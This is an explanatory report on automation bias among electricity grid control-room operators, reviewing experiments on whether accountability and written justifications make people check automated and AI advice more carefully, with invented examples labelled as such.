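# Using accountability and required justifications to reduce automation bias among power grid operators

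## Automated advice in the grid control room and what accountability means

Power grid operators run the high-voltage electricity network from control rooms staffed around the clock. They keep generation equal to demand, hold voltages and line flows within limits, and restore supply after a failure. Operators get nearly all their information about the state of the grid through software, and a growing share of that software also recommends actions. An automated advisory is a recommendation, warning or forecast that software gives an operator, who decides whether to act on it.

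People who work with automated advice tend to check less for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. One possible remedy is to hold operators accountable for how they use the advice. They would log the advisory, state their reasons for accepting or rejecting it (a justification requirement), and later discuss the entry with a colleague or supervisor. Experiments in other settings suggest that accountability can reduce automation bias, but applying their results to a grid control room is an inference, and its reliability depends partly on operators' daily work and the kind of advice they get.

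### What operators do and which tools advise them

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's bulk power system, defines three main roles in real-time operation. A balancing authority matches generation to demand and keeps reserves ready. A transmission operator watches lines, transformers and voltages and switches equipment in and out of service. A reliability coordinator oversees a wider area that usually contains several of each.

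Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, report that operators often perform several tasks at once during an event, each with its own deadline, and that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. Some routine tasks are dull enough to make mistakes more likely, and some emergency tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform one in a whole career. The tools have few links between them, so operators read the outputs separately and draw the conclusions themselves.

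The main tools form a chain:

1. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) brings in measurements and the open or closed position of each circuit breaker, and carries the operator's commands out to the equipment.
2. The state estimator combines those readings with a model of the network and computes the voltages and flows that fit them best, including at places where a meter has failed. The breaker positions determine the layout of the model. If the breaker at the end of a line reads open, the model leaves that line out.
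3. Real-time contingency analysis starts from the estimate, removes one line, transformer or generator at a time in simulation, and lists the limits that each loss would break.
4. Dispatch software, often a program called security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED), computes the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within the limits. Shifting output from one plant to another to relieve a line is called redispatch.

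Automatic generation control also adjusts power plants, but it does so without an operator's decision, so its signals are not advisories.

A wrong input early in the chain can spoil everything after it. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages 90% of the state's electric load, reports a similar problem. Most of the pricing anomalies in ERCOT's real-time market came from erroneous input data to its Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch (SCED), and some issues could go unnoticed for over six months with the existing rule-based detection. The review doesn't report whether operators acted on these pricing errors, but the errors show that a computed dispatch can be wrong for a long time without any visible failure.

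Machine learning adds forecasts to this set. ERCOT uses it to predict the charge left in the system's batteries and the demand of large flexible loads. It makes these forecasts two hours, a day and a week ahead and updates them hourly. The same review mentions language models that suggest actions to operators only as a potential use.

Recommenders go further than forecasts by proposing what to do. Contingency analysis shows operators what would go wrong, but they must rely on procedures and experience to find a remedy. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) studied ACAT, an early-stage neural network that also proposes the remedy. They had only one pilot participant, so the study provides a method for measuring how operators use such a tool but doesn't estimate how much they rely on it.

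Language models have since come into daily use, at least in outage planning. California's grid operator, CAISO, began a pilot with the software company OATI in 2025 (Smart Energy International, *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*, 2025). Khuhro (2026), an OATI executive, describes the system as live in production in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. According to this vendor account, the system analyzes more than 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes each night and flags anomalies, and human reviewers keep the final authority. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* quotes a developer as saying "we're not really doing predictions here". An anomaly flag is still a form of advice, though, and a reviewer who comes to depend on flags may stop reading the requests that have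 none.

Tools that advise operators more directly are under development. NREL, a US national laboratory, has built eGridGPT, a language-model system meant to support operators' decisions. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support operators in real time.

### Automation bias and the two errors it produces

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) note that it can occur even when more accurate information contradicts the aid.

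An omission error means missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it. For example, an operator may not notice that a line is nearing its limit because no alarm sounded. A commission error means following a wrong advisory although other available information contradicts it. The contradicting information matters for accountability because without it, accepting the advisory was bad luck, and requiring the operator to explain the decision would not have helped.

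Verification is checking an advisory against information that does not depend on the tool that issued it. An operator who doubts a redispatch advisory may open the contingency analysis and find that it agrees, but this does not verify the advisory, because both results rest on the same state estimate and share its errors. The line's flow meter or a phone call to the substation provides better evidence. These checks take time, and an earlier review that Romeo and Conti summarize found that people are more likely to trust automation too much when its output is harder to verify.

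The aim of an accountability scheme is calibrated reliance, which means accepting advisories when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Wenskovitch and colleagues distinguish misuse, where people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, where they reject its capabilities. A justification requirement that made operators ignore good advice to avoid the writing would replace misuse with disuse.

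### An experiment with and without an aid

In *Automation*, the final report of a NASA-funded project, Skitka tested whether people miss events even when no machine is helping them. In a simplified flight simulation, 80 undergraduates each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right.

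For six events the aid gave no prompt. The aided students missed 2.44 of the six on average, and the unaided students missed 0.18. On another six events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed 3.92 of them with the correct readings on the same screen. Yet the aided group did better over the whole task, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. (The report's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the six unannounced events at 65%, which does not fit 2.44 misses. The right figure would be 59%.)

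The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it was right. It led to a little over 2 fewer correct responses on the events it failed to announce and, by subtraction, about 4 fewer on those where its instruction was wrong, for a net gain of 5. At these rates, the aid would no longer produce a net gain once it failed on about one event in five, assuming people behaved the same way and every event counted equally. On a grid, however, a missed overload can outweigh a great many routine successes, so a tool that improves average performance may still need safeguards for the cases that matter most.

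The students followed wrong instructions even though they rated the aid as about 82% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable, so simple overconfidence in the aid does not explain these results. In the questionnaire, students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and at least 0.59 for commission errors. It is therefore plausible that handing responsibility back to the person would help. The evidence is weak, though, because the students answered after the task, and those who had relied on the aid may simply have described what they had done.

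The result may not apply directly to grid operators. The students were novices, while operators are trained professionals, which might reduce the bias. But the students' instruments never failed, and a check took one glance. Operators' telemetry can be wrong, and a real check may mean leaving the screen, which might increase the bias.

### What accountability is, tested on a wrong breaker status

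Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain and defend one's conduct to someone whose judgement matters. Operators must expect this beforehand, because a surprise review cannot have changed how they checked the automated advice. Accountability is easily confused with responsibility, legal liability and surveillance, and an invented case helps to distinguish them.

Suppose that two parallel lines, North and South, feed a city. The breaker on North is closed, but a faulty contact reports it as open, and the state estimator drops North from the network. Estimators test for inconsistent data and catch many such faults, but suppose this one gets through. Without North in the model, contingency analysis predicts that the loss of a third line would overload South. The dispatch tool recommends shifting 80 megawatts of output from a cheap plant to a more expensive one, and the operator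 accepts within seconds. Throughout, the SCADA display shows 150 megawatts flowing on North, which an open line cannot carry. The expensive plant runs for two hours and nothing fails.

This was a commission error, because a reading within the operator's reach contradicted the advisory. What the operator owed to whom is a separate matter:

- **Responsibility** is the duty that comes with a role. The operator at that desk was responsible for the redispatch whether or not anybody ever asked about it.
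- **Accountability** was present only if the operator expected that someone might ask for the reasons.
- **Legal liability** is exposure to penalties or damages under law or contract. With no damage there is probably nobody to compensate. A breach of a rule could still bring a penalty, perhaps on the company and not on the operator.
- **Surveillance** is the collection of data about conduct. A screen recording would show an acceptance after four seconds and no visit to the North display. It would not show whether the operator had looked at that flow a minute earlier and misread it, which is the sort of thing one learns by asking.

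A control room can therefore have close surveillance and clearly assigned responsibilities but little accountability, because no one has to explain their decisions. Grid operators already have to record certain events and actions, but this does not by itself lead them to expect that they will have to defend their reasoning.

Outcome accountability means judging operators on how a decision turned out. By that standard the operator did fine, apart from some extra fuel cost that might never be traced to the breaker. Process accountability means judging operators on how they reached the decision, whatever the result. By that standard the operator failed by accepting the advisory without looking at the flow on North.

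A second operator receives the same advisory on a night when North's flow meter is out of order. She finds no outage scheduled for North, calls the substation and gets no answer. She then accepts the redispatch, because an unnecessary cost is better than a possible overload. Process accountability can distinguish her from the first operator, but outcome accountability cannot, because the result is the same.

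The case supports process accountability for a reason particular to grids. Operators run the network with enough margin to survive the loss of a component, so many wrong advisories will presumably pass without incident, as this one did, and reviewers will learn very little from outcomes about which operators check the advice. But process accountability is harder for the reviewer, who must find out what the operator could have known at the time and distinguish a real check from one done only for form.

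### An invented control room

Whether an accountability scheme is practical, and whether its effect can be measured, depends on how many advisories there are and how many are wrong. The later calculations use a hypothetical control room with invented figures. It has two 12-hour shifts a day and 40 advisories a shift, or one every 18 minutes on average. Six of the 40 are high-consequence, meaning that a wrong decision could overload equipment or interrupt supply. One advisory in 200 is wrong, and the error rate is the same for high-consequence advisories as for the rest.

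| | Per shift | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| All advisories | 40 | 29,200 |
| High-consequence advisories | 6 | 4,380 |
| Wrong advisories | 0.2 | 146 |
| Wrong high-consequence advisories | 0.03 | about 22 |

A wrong advisory comes up about once in five shifts, and a wrong high-consequence one about once in 33 shifts. If the operators accepted every advisory unread, they would be right 99.5% of the time but would still act on about 22 wrong high-consequence advisories a year. A high rate of correct decisions is therefore almost no evidence that anyone is checking. The table also leaves out problems the tools never report, so omission errors would have to be counted separately.

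## What experiments show about accountability and checking automated aids

In Skitka's monitoring experiment, off-loading responsibility was linked to making errors, but that link doesn't show whether handing responsibility back would reduce them. Testing this requires giving all participants the same imperfect aid and making only some of them accountable. Researchers have tried this in simulated cockpits, in combat and office tasks, and recently with generative AI. The results don't all agree, partly because the studies varied different conditions and measured different outcomes.

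Some studies counted errors, and others observed whether participants checked the aid. A participant who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge that contradicts it, or may have looked and believed the aid anyway. Error counts can't distinguish these two cases, which Skitka treats as competing explanations of commission errors. Accountability has to make people look in the first case and change how they weigh the evidence in the second. A record of which pages people opened, and for how long, is a closer measure of checking, although someone can open a page without reading it.

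The studies also differ in how they decided who counted as accountable. Some assigned participants at random, so the groups differed at the start only by chance, and a clear difference in their later behaviour is probably an effect of accountability. Others sorted participants by how accountable they said they felt, and those groups may also have differed in diligence, experience or other traits linked to that feeling. Several of the early results come from this second, weaker method.

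### Students in simulated cockpits

This work goes back at least to 1994, when Heers, Marchioro and colleagues published *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task*, a single page in a conference volume. Longer reports followed in 1996.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, drew participants from two populations and had them work in a simulated cockpit. Participants who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias. This result compares people by how accountable they felt, so it does not show that those whom the experimenters made accountable did better than the rest.

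The same caution applies to *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), which describes two parallel experiments in which students and commercial pilots, respectively, performed simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both experiments, participants who reported feeling answerable for how they worked with the automation checked significantly more often that it was working correctly, and made significantly fewer errors related to it, than those who reported no such feeling. This result is more informative because it covers verification as well as errors. But the two 1996 papers share most of their authors and may describe overlapping data, so counting them as independent confirmations would be a mistake.

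The most direct positive result comes from an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. *Check the box!* (2023), a later experiment on personnel selection, summarizes their finding that making people responsible for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, reduced automation bias in a flight simulation. The experimenters imposed the responsibility, so the result supports a causal claim.

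It is less clear whether the accountable students checked more, because later accounts describe the evidence differently. *Check the box!* says they verified the system's recommendations more. Wilkins's (2019) master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes the critical measure as the errors that participants noticed or failed to notice. Because the correct readings were available, fewer errors make more checking plausible, but this is an inference, so the 2000 experiment is best used as evidence about errors.

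Wilkins also points out that in the earlier experiments the researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed present. People tend to comply with an authority who is in the room, but an operator at three in the morning may have no supervisor nearby and may expect questions only days later. A scheme that relies on later discussion will work only if expecting those questions is enough to make operators check the automated aid.

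### Airline pilots who felt accountable

The evidence that imposed accountability helps looks weaker for professionals. In one simulator experiment, glass-cockpit pilots (who fly with electronic displays and flight computers) met situations in which the automation failed or misled them. The experimenters' accountability demands did not significantly affect the pilots' performance. A link appeared only in a later analysis, in which pilots who reported an internalized sense of accountability for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

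This correlation does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking. If it did, and if the imposed demands had made pilots feel accountable, then pilots under those demands should have done better on average, but they showed no significant improvement. The pilots' feelings of accountability must have varied largely for other reasons, such as temperament, training or their airline's habits. A careful pilot may well both feel accountable and check the instruments, without the feeling causing the checks.

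Cross-checking could also have led pilots to report feeling accountable, rather than the reverse. If the pilots gave their reports after flying, those who had just cross-checked everything would have found it easy to say that they felt accountable. The result also needs to be confirmed in a new experiment, because the researchers made the comparison after the fact. Pilots can be grouped in many ways, and some groupings will match differences in performance by chance.

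The accountability demands had no detectable effect on the pilots, but an experiment can miss a modest effect. Or pilots may already feel so accountable that instructions add little. The same might be true of certified grid operators, in which case a new scheme would change their behaviour less than it would change a student's. This is an inference from one profession to another, and nobody in these experiments worked in a grid control room.

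When the pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that would be expected in such a situation but had not been there. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on explanations. If the operator from the breaker example in the previous section were asked about the redispatch a week later, he might sincerely recall seeing no flow on the North line, because an open line should carry none, even though the display had shown 150 megawatts. A reviewer would have to compare his account with the stored display data to discover the error.

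### A combat task and a shared hospital

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a simulated combat-identification task in which 52 undergraduates searched a display with an automated aid. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and the experimenters held some students accountable. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors than students with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among the accountable students.

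This pattern is encouraging because it suggests that accountability protects people from a bad aid, but it is not conclusive. A difference between two groups can vanish because the worse group improves or because the better group gets worse, and only improvement would be a benefit. The groups were also probably small, since an even split of the 52 students over the four combinations would have put only 13 in each. The reported measure was identification errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the accountable students looked more carefully or just distrusted the aid.

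Both aids were also far less reliable than anything a control room would keep in service. People soon notice that an aid is unreliable when it is wrong on one trial in five, or two in five. In the invented control room, one advisory in 200 is wrong, and an operator may work for weeks without meeting a wrong one that matters. Accountability would have to keep operators checking even though they almost never find an error, which is harder than keeping these students checking.

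In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) had 40 participants work with an AI agent as partners on a resource-management task. According to Wilkins's thesis, which apparently describes the same experiment, each participant ran a simulated hospital next to one run by the agent. Each patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon. Participants could lend staff to the agent, which shared roughly as much in return.

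Half of the participants read in their training slides that an expert would interview them afterwards "to justify your strategies". The others heard that a hard-drive failure had stopped the data collection, and an unplugged drive lay beside the computer to make this believable. After a 16-minute trial, the groups compared as follows:

| Average per participant | Expected an interview | Believed nothing was recorded |
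|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated by the participant | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.55 | 135.8 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in the total is not. Accountable participants became more generous and their partners gained at their expense, but there was no clear gain for the two hospitals together. León and colleagues also report that the accountable group took longer to decide. The two groups reported similar workloads and felt about equally prepared to justify their decisions.

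Expecting an interview therefore changed participants' behaviour without an authority figure running the session, which partly answers the objection about the earlier studies. Participants may have shifted towards conduct that is easy to defend, such as helping a partner. In a control room, the equivalent might be the conservative choice, which costs more but attracts fewer questions. The experiment provides little evidence about verification, since the agent gave no advice that participants could check. The comparison group also believed that nobody was recording them. Control rooms already keep records, so adding a justification requirement there would be a smaller change than in this experiment.

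### A personnel-selection experiment that recorded checking

The clearest test of whether people check more carefully when told they will be questioned used an office task. In *Check the box!*, 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, played personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. A dashboard rated every applicant, and the experimenters planted three mistakes in the ratings for each job. The dashboard rated two applicants too high even though they lacked an essential qualification, and one too low because it did not recognize an academic title. Participants could not find the mistakes on the overview page and had to open the applicants' individual pages. Software recorded their time, clicks and page visits.

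All participants received basic information about the dashboard. One group read nothing more. Another group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was therefore essential to verify the ratings. The responsibility group read about the European data protection rule against purely automated decisions, followed by the statement "you are obligated to verify the dashboard's assessment". They also read that they were responsible for the selection and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. No questions followed, but the participants did not know this while they worked.

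| Average per participant | Basic information | Warned about errors | Responsible, expecting questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages visited, first job | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Seconds on interview transcripts, second job | 15.22 | 32.22 | 17.77 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

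The responsibility group did not differ significantly from the basic group on any measure of checking. This is the closest these experiments come to testing a justification requirement with a record of what people did, but the result is imprecise. In the first job, the responsibility group visited 2.15 more detail pages on average than the basic group, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.90 fewer to 8.20 more. The interval includes both zero and the 6.86 extra pages that the warning produced, so the result doesn't show a benefit of responsibility, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable one.

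On a five-point scale, participants in the responsibility group agreed more strongly than those in the basic group (3.50 against 2.64) that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, but the software recorded no significant increase in checking. This gap between reported and recorded checking is another reason for caution about the pilots who said they felt accountable. It also suggests that an operator's statement "I verified this" is weak evidence unless a system record supports it.

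The warning about errors did better, but the results were inconsistent. Of 18 comparisons of checking between the warned and basic groups, 4 were significant. In both jobs, the warned group spent less time on average on the main applicant pages than the basic group. In the second job, the significant extra effort went into reading transcripts of chatbot interviews, although the planted mistakes could be found on the applicant pages. The warned group visited more pages but did not choose significantly better applicants. One reason may be that the groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement.

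Across all participants, those who spent more time and opened more pages where the mistakes were visible did make better choices, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. These correlations may not be causal either, because people who are good at the task may also look at more pages. Still, they fit the idea that checking helps when people look at the right information, such as the flow on the North line in the breaker example.

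### Experiments with generative AI and algorithmic advice

Large language models give fluent answers that can look right even when they are wrong, and a person who has to check them may see little reason to. Le and Kunz call this problem AI complacency, meaning that employees intentionally neglect to validate AI output even when it contains errors. *When humans stop thinking*, which they published in 2026, reports six experiments on the problem with 1,370 participants in all, including one experiment with 160 service employees from different industries.

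One study focused on accountability for checking an AI's output. When this accountability was low, people became complacent, which led them to confirm false output more often. High task complexity and heavy workload strengthened this effect. Complacency reduced people's willingness to oversee the AI more strongly when their work depended closely on that of colleagues.

This is the largest body of evidence in favour of accountability, and it concerns current AI tools. However, two of the outcomes, "commission error tendency" and "willingness to oversee AI output", are, judging by their names, inclinations rather than behaviour. Participants in *Check the box!* reported more checking than the software recorded, so results about inclinations need confirmation from records of behaviour.

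If a lack of accountability does the most harm when people are busy, as the workload finding suggests, an accountability scheme could help operators most during a disturbance, when alarms and advisories arrive together. That is also when writing a justification would burden them most. This is an inference, because Le and Kunz did not study grids, and a disturbance puts more pressure on people than most service work does.

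In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat study selective adherence, the habit of following an algorithm's advice when it matches one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. They had found this habit in an earlier survey experiment with Dutch participants. Their follow-up repeats that experiment but makes some participants, chosen at random, accountable before they decide. They hypothesize that accountability will weaken the habit, but their conference abstract gives no results.

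Selective adherence would be a problem for operators too. An operator who expects congestion on a certain line may readily accept a redispatch that relieves it and question only the advisories that surprise him. He might reject a reasonable share of advisories without verifying any. An evaluation would have to count overrides separately for advisories that matched the operator's expectations and those that didn't, because the total would hide the pattern.

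### A second crew member, a prompt and a lesson about errors

Skitka tested several simpler alternatives to accountability in a further experiment with 144 students. The students did the same flight task as before, shortened to four trials, with the same number of unannounced events and wrong instructions. The experiment did not vary accountability to a reviewer.

Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped watch for events and solved multiplication problems that stood in for other cockpit duties. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. During training, the experimenters told some crews that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and others that they must.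 They told a third group to verify and also explained that people over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them.

The second crew member had no significant effect on either kind of error, and neither did the prompt. On average participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Training changed only the commission errors:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
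|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told to verify and taught about the two error types | 2.59 |

The lesson cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training, though students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. According to Skitka's report, they also did significantly better than students who were only ordered to verify, but the printed figures make this doubtful. The report gives an F value, which compares the differences between groups with the spread within them, of 12.80 for training. With 32 crews in each training condition, the printed averages and standard deviations yield only about 3.8. At that value, training still has a significant effect and the lesson's advantage over ordinary training holds, but the gap of 0.72 errors between the lesson and the order to verify would no longer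 be significant.

Even with this correction, the crew experiment and *Check the box!* had similar results. In both, simply having a duty to verify produced no significant gain, whereas people who learned that the aid makes mistakes did better on at least some measures. Knowing how a tool fails gives a person something to look for, which a duty alone does not. The similarity is only suggestive, because both experiments were small enough to miss a moderate effect of the duty.

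The pairs are relevant to control rooms, which usually have more than one person on shift. A second operator may not make the first accountable just by being there. In the experiment, the co-pilot's tasks did not include asking why the pilot had followed an instruction, and each student could leave the monitoring to the other. Skitka's report discusses this risk as social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when a group shares a task. A colleague who expects to question decisions might have a different effect, but the experiment did not test this.

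None of the remedies reduced omission errors. An accountability scheme may also fail to reduce them if operators make log entries only when the software issues an advisory. When it reports nothing, the operator has nothing to accept, reject or justify, and the log doesn't show that the operator failed to check a power line.

### Process accountability and verification

General research on judgement gives some support to the claim that process accountability makes people think more carefully than outcome accountability does. People who design accountability schemes are often advised to judge the process on these grounds. Experiments with automated aids provide much less evidence on the claim, as a list of what the participants had to answer for shows.

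| Study | What people answered for | How the groups were formed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burdick and colleagues | Accuracy or performance | By perceived accountability | Less automation bias |
| Mosier and colleagues | Strategies of using the automation | By perceived accountability | More verification, fewer errors |
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) | Overall performance or accuracy | By the experimenters | Less automation bias |
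| León and colleagues | Decision strategy | By the experimenters | More sharing, slower decisions |
| *Check the box!* | The selection and the reasoning behind it | By the experimenters | No significant change in checking |
| Le and Kunz | Monitoring the AI's output | By the experimenters | Less complacency, fewer false confirmations |

In the flight simulations, the most direct positive result came from holding people accountable for performance and accuracy, which are closer to outcomes than to process. The flight result from Mosier and colleagues does concern process, but it is based on how accountable people felt. Two studies imposed accountability for strategy or reasoning, but one had no advice to verify and the other found no significant increase in verification. The combat study can't be classified this way because its published summary doesn't specify what people were accountable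 for.

*Check the box!* offers the distinction between responsibility for process and for outcome as a possible explanation for its null result. Earlier research had found that people perform better when they are responsible for the decision process, but not when they are responsible for the outcome. This explanation fits the instructions poorly because participants read that they were responsible for the selection decision but also expected questions about their reasoning, which is a process demand. The paper also suggests, more convincingly, that people in a laboratory expect to be evaluated anyway, so the basic group felt some responsibility too and the difference between the groups shrank.

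Le and Kunz provide the best support for process accountability, because their participants had to answer for their process, which includes checking. But they also found that accountability for performance outcomes weakened the link between complacency and commission errors, which suggests that outcome accountability helps too. None of the studies in the table shows that process accountability makes people check an automated aid more than outcome accountability does.

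Accountability for accuracy may have worked well in the cockpit simulations because participants had an obvious way to be accurate, which was to check a gauge that was always right. It might work less well on a grid, where nearly all advisories are right and operators can usually be accurate without checking them, as the breaker example showed. The case for process accountability in control rooms therefore rests more on this difference than on the experiments.

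### Carrying the results into a control room

The experiments also lasted minutes or, in Skitka's longer one, a little over an hour of flying. Wilkins points out that no one knows how long the effects of accountability last. Operators would write entries and discuss them for years, and the experiments were too short to show whether expecting questions would make checking a habit or whether the effect would fade once operators learned which sentences satisfy a reviewer.

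The invented control room receives about 22 wrong high-consequence advisories a year. Its operators would accept about 14 of them if they followed wrong advice as often as the students with ordinary training, and about 9 if they followed it as often as the students who learned about the error types. Both figures could be far too high or far too low, because real operators know their network, but real contradictions are harder to find than a gauge on the same screen. The experiments provide no comparable figure for a written justification.

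Counts of omission and commission errors also leave out disuse, such as when an operator rejects sound advice to look vigilant. Disuse could easily be the larger problem. The same control room receives about 4,360 correct high-consequence advisories a year. If the prospect of a review led operators to reject one in a hundred of these without good reason, they would make about 44 unnecessary overrides a year, twice the number of wrong advisories.

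## Choosing what operators answer for, to whom and when

An accountability scheme could make operators check more, or it could make them reject sound advice to look vigilant. The outcome probably depends on the details of the scheme. Psychologists have studied such details for decades, mostly in tasks without an automated aid. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

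Tetlock later said in an interview with Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. In the forms that help, people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision. They respect the audience but don't know its views, and they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

A control room therefore has to choose whether to judge process or outcome, how much operators know about the reviewer's opinions, when they give their reasons, and who reviews them.

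### Process or outcome

Outcome accountability requires people to be right but gives them no guidance on how. It can also make them anxious, because results depend partly on luck. Process accountability reassures people that a sound method will protect them if the result is bad, and it draws their attention to how they use information.

Many laboratory results fit this account. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments in which process accountability led to a more thorough search for information and made people less likely to keep investing in a failing project. They also cite Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), who found that it produced better-calibrated probability judgements. (Judgements are well calibrated if, for example, the events that a person calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

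Patil and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that these results carry over to organizations. In most of the experiments, participants under process accountability did not know which procedures the evaluator considered good, so they had to find a method that anyone would accept. Employees usually know, because their organization has written procedures. The process group also expected an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel valued, while several experiments, including the one by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, offered the outcome group only money for good results. So part of the apparent benefit of process accountability may come from respectful treatment.

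The benefit doesn't always appear in laboratory studies either. One paper is titled *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*. The benefit may depend on the task. In research that Patil and colleagues summarize, outcome accountability reduced performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required people to take in a whole pattern. Comparing a breaker status with a flow reading is closer to the analytical kind, so this research slightly favours process accountability for verification.

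The longest test favours outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament to answer for process, outcome or both. Over ten months, the volunteers could forecast up to 137 political and economic events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All three groups had the same training in good forecasting practice.

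The outcome group received scores for accuracy. The process group received a monthly score based half on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half on how other forecasters rated the group members' written reasons. The Brier score in the table is the squared distance between forecast and result, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible).

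| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Views of a written reason that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Process and outcome equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the tournament. The lead was less clear among individual forecasters, for whom it was significant on the Brier score but not on a second measure of accuracy. Process accountability helped people share what they knew, since readers found the process group's reasons more persuasive. Forecasters who answered for both outcome and process were individually about as accurate as the outcome group, and their reasons were almost as persuasive as the process group's.

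A comparison group with no accountability scored much worse (0.41) than a group that answered for outcomes (0.28), but this is weaker evidence because, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, the two groups were not well matched.

Chang and colleagues suggest that forecasters learned things from results that were not in the guidelines. The tournament suited this kind of learning because every question had a definite answer and forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month. Operators get far less feedback. In the invented control room, an operator who works 180 shifts a year decides on 1,080 high-consequence advisories, of which about five are wrong. An operator who accepts them all may never learn which ones were wrong.

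Even a known outcome can be hard to interpret. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses how an intelligence analyst's correct warning can look false because someone acted on it in time. Likewise, if a grid operator redispatches 80 megawatts and the line does not overload, nobody sees whether it would have overloaded otherwise.

Engineers can sometimes determine afterwards whether an advisory was right, regardless of the outcome on the grid. In the breaker example, nothing failed, but a corrected breaker status would show that the redispatch was unnecessary. Holding operators accountable for this kind of correctness resembles the accountability for accuracy that worked in the flight simulation. It would have exposed the first operator's error, but it would also have counted against the second operator, who had no working meter and tried to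 call the substation.

A reasonable compromise is to judge operators on how they verified the advisory, and to tell them whether it was right whenever engineers find out. The tournament result still counts against this approach, because the process group there also learned how events turned out and still did worse. The main reason to use process accountability is that grid operation produces few outcomes that can be used to judge operators.

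### When following the procedure becomes the goal

Process accountability ranges from strict versions, which prescribe every step, to loose ones, which ask people to explain their decision without telling them what a good explanation contains. Most laboratory experiments use loose versions. Chang and colleagues chose a middle version, with guidelines that forecasters could apply as they saw fit.

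A strict version is easy to audit, but it can teach people to conform. Patil and colleagues argue that employees who answer for following well-defined procedures may follow even defective ones, because no one can blame them for doing so. Suppose operators must open the contingency analysis before accepting a redispatch. The first operator in the breaker example could have complied perfectly and still missed the error, because the contingency analysis is not independent of the advisory.

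Operators should therefore have to explain what information, independent of the tool, supported their decision. A list of suggested checks can help, provided that operators may depart from it and say why. This advice is inferred from the research on conformity, and nobody has compared strict and loose versions of such a list in a control room.

Having to give reasons can also lead people to use irrelevant information. Tetlock and Mellers cite research in which accountable people became more easily distracted by cues with little diagnostic value. Someone who expects questions may want to show that he considered everything. An operator might write that the weather was mild, the demand forecast was normal and yesterday's advisory was similar. All of this may be true, but it doesn't show whether the North breaker was open. A reviewer who rewards long entries would encourage operators to add such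 details.

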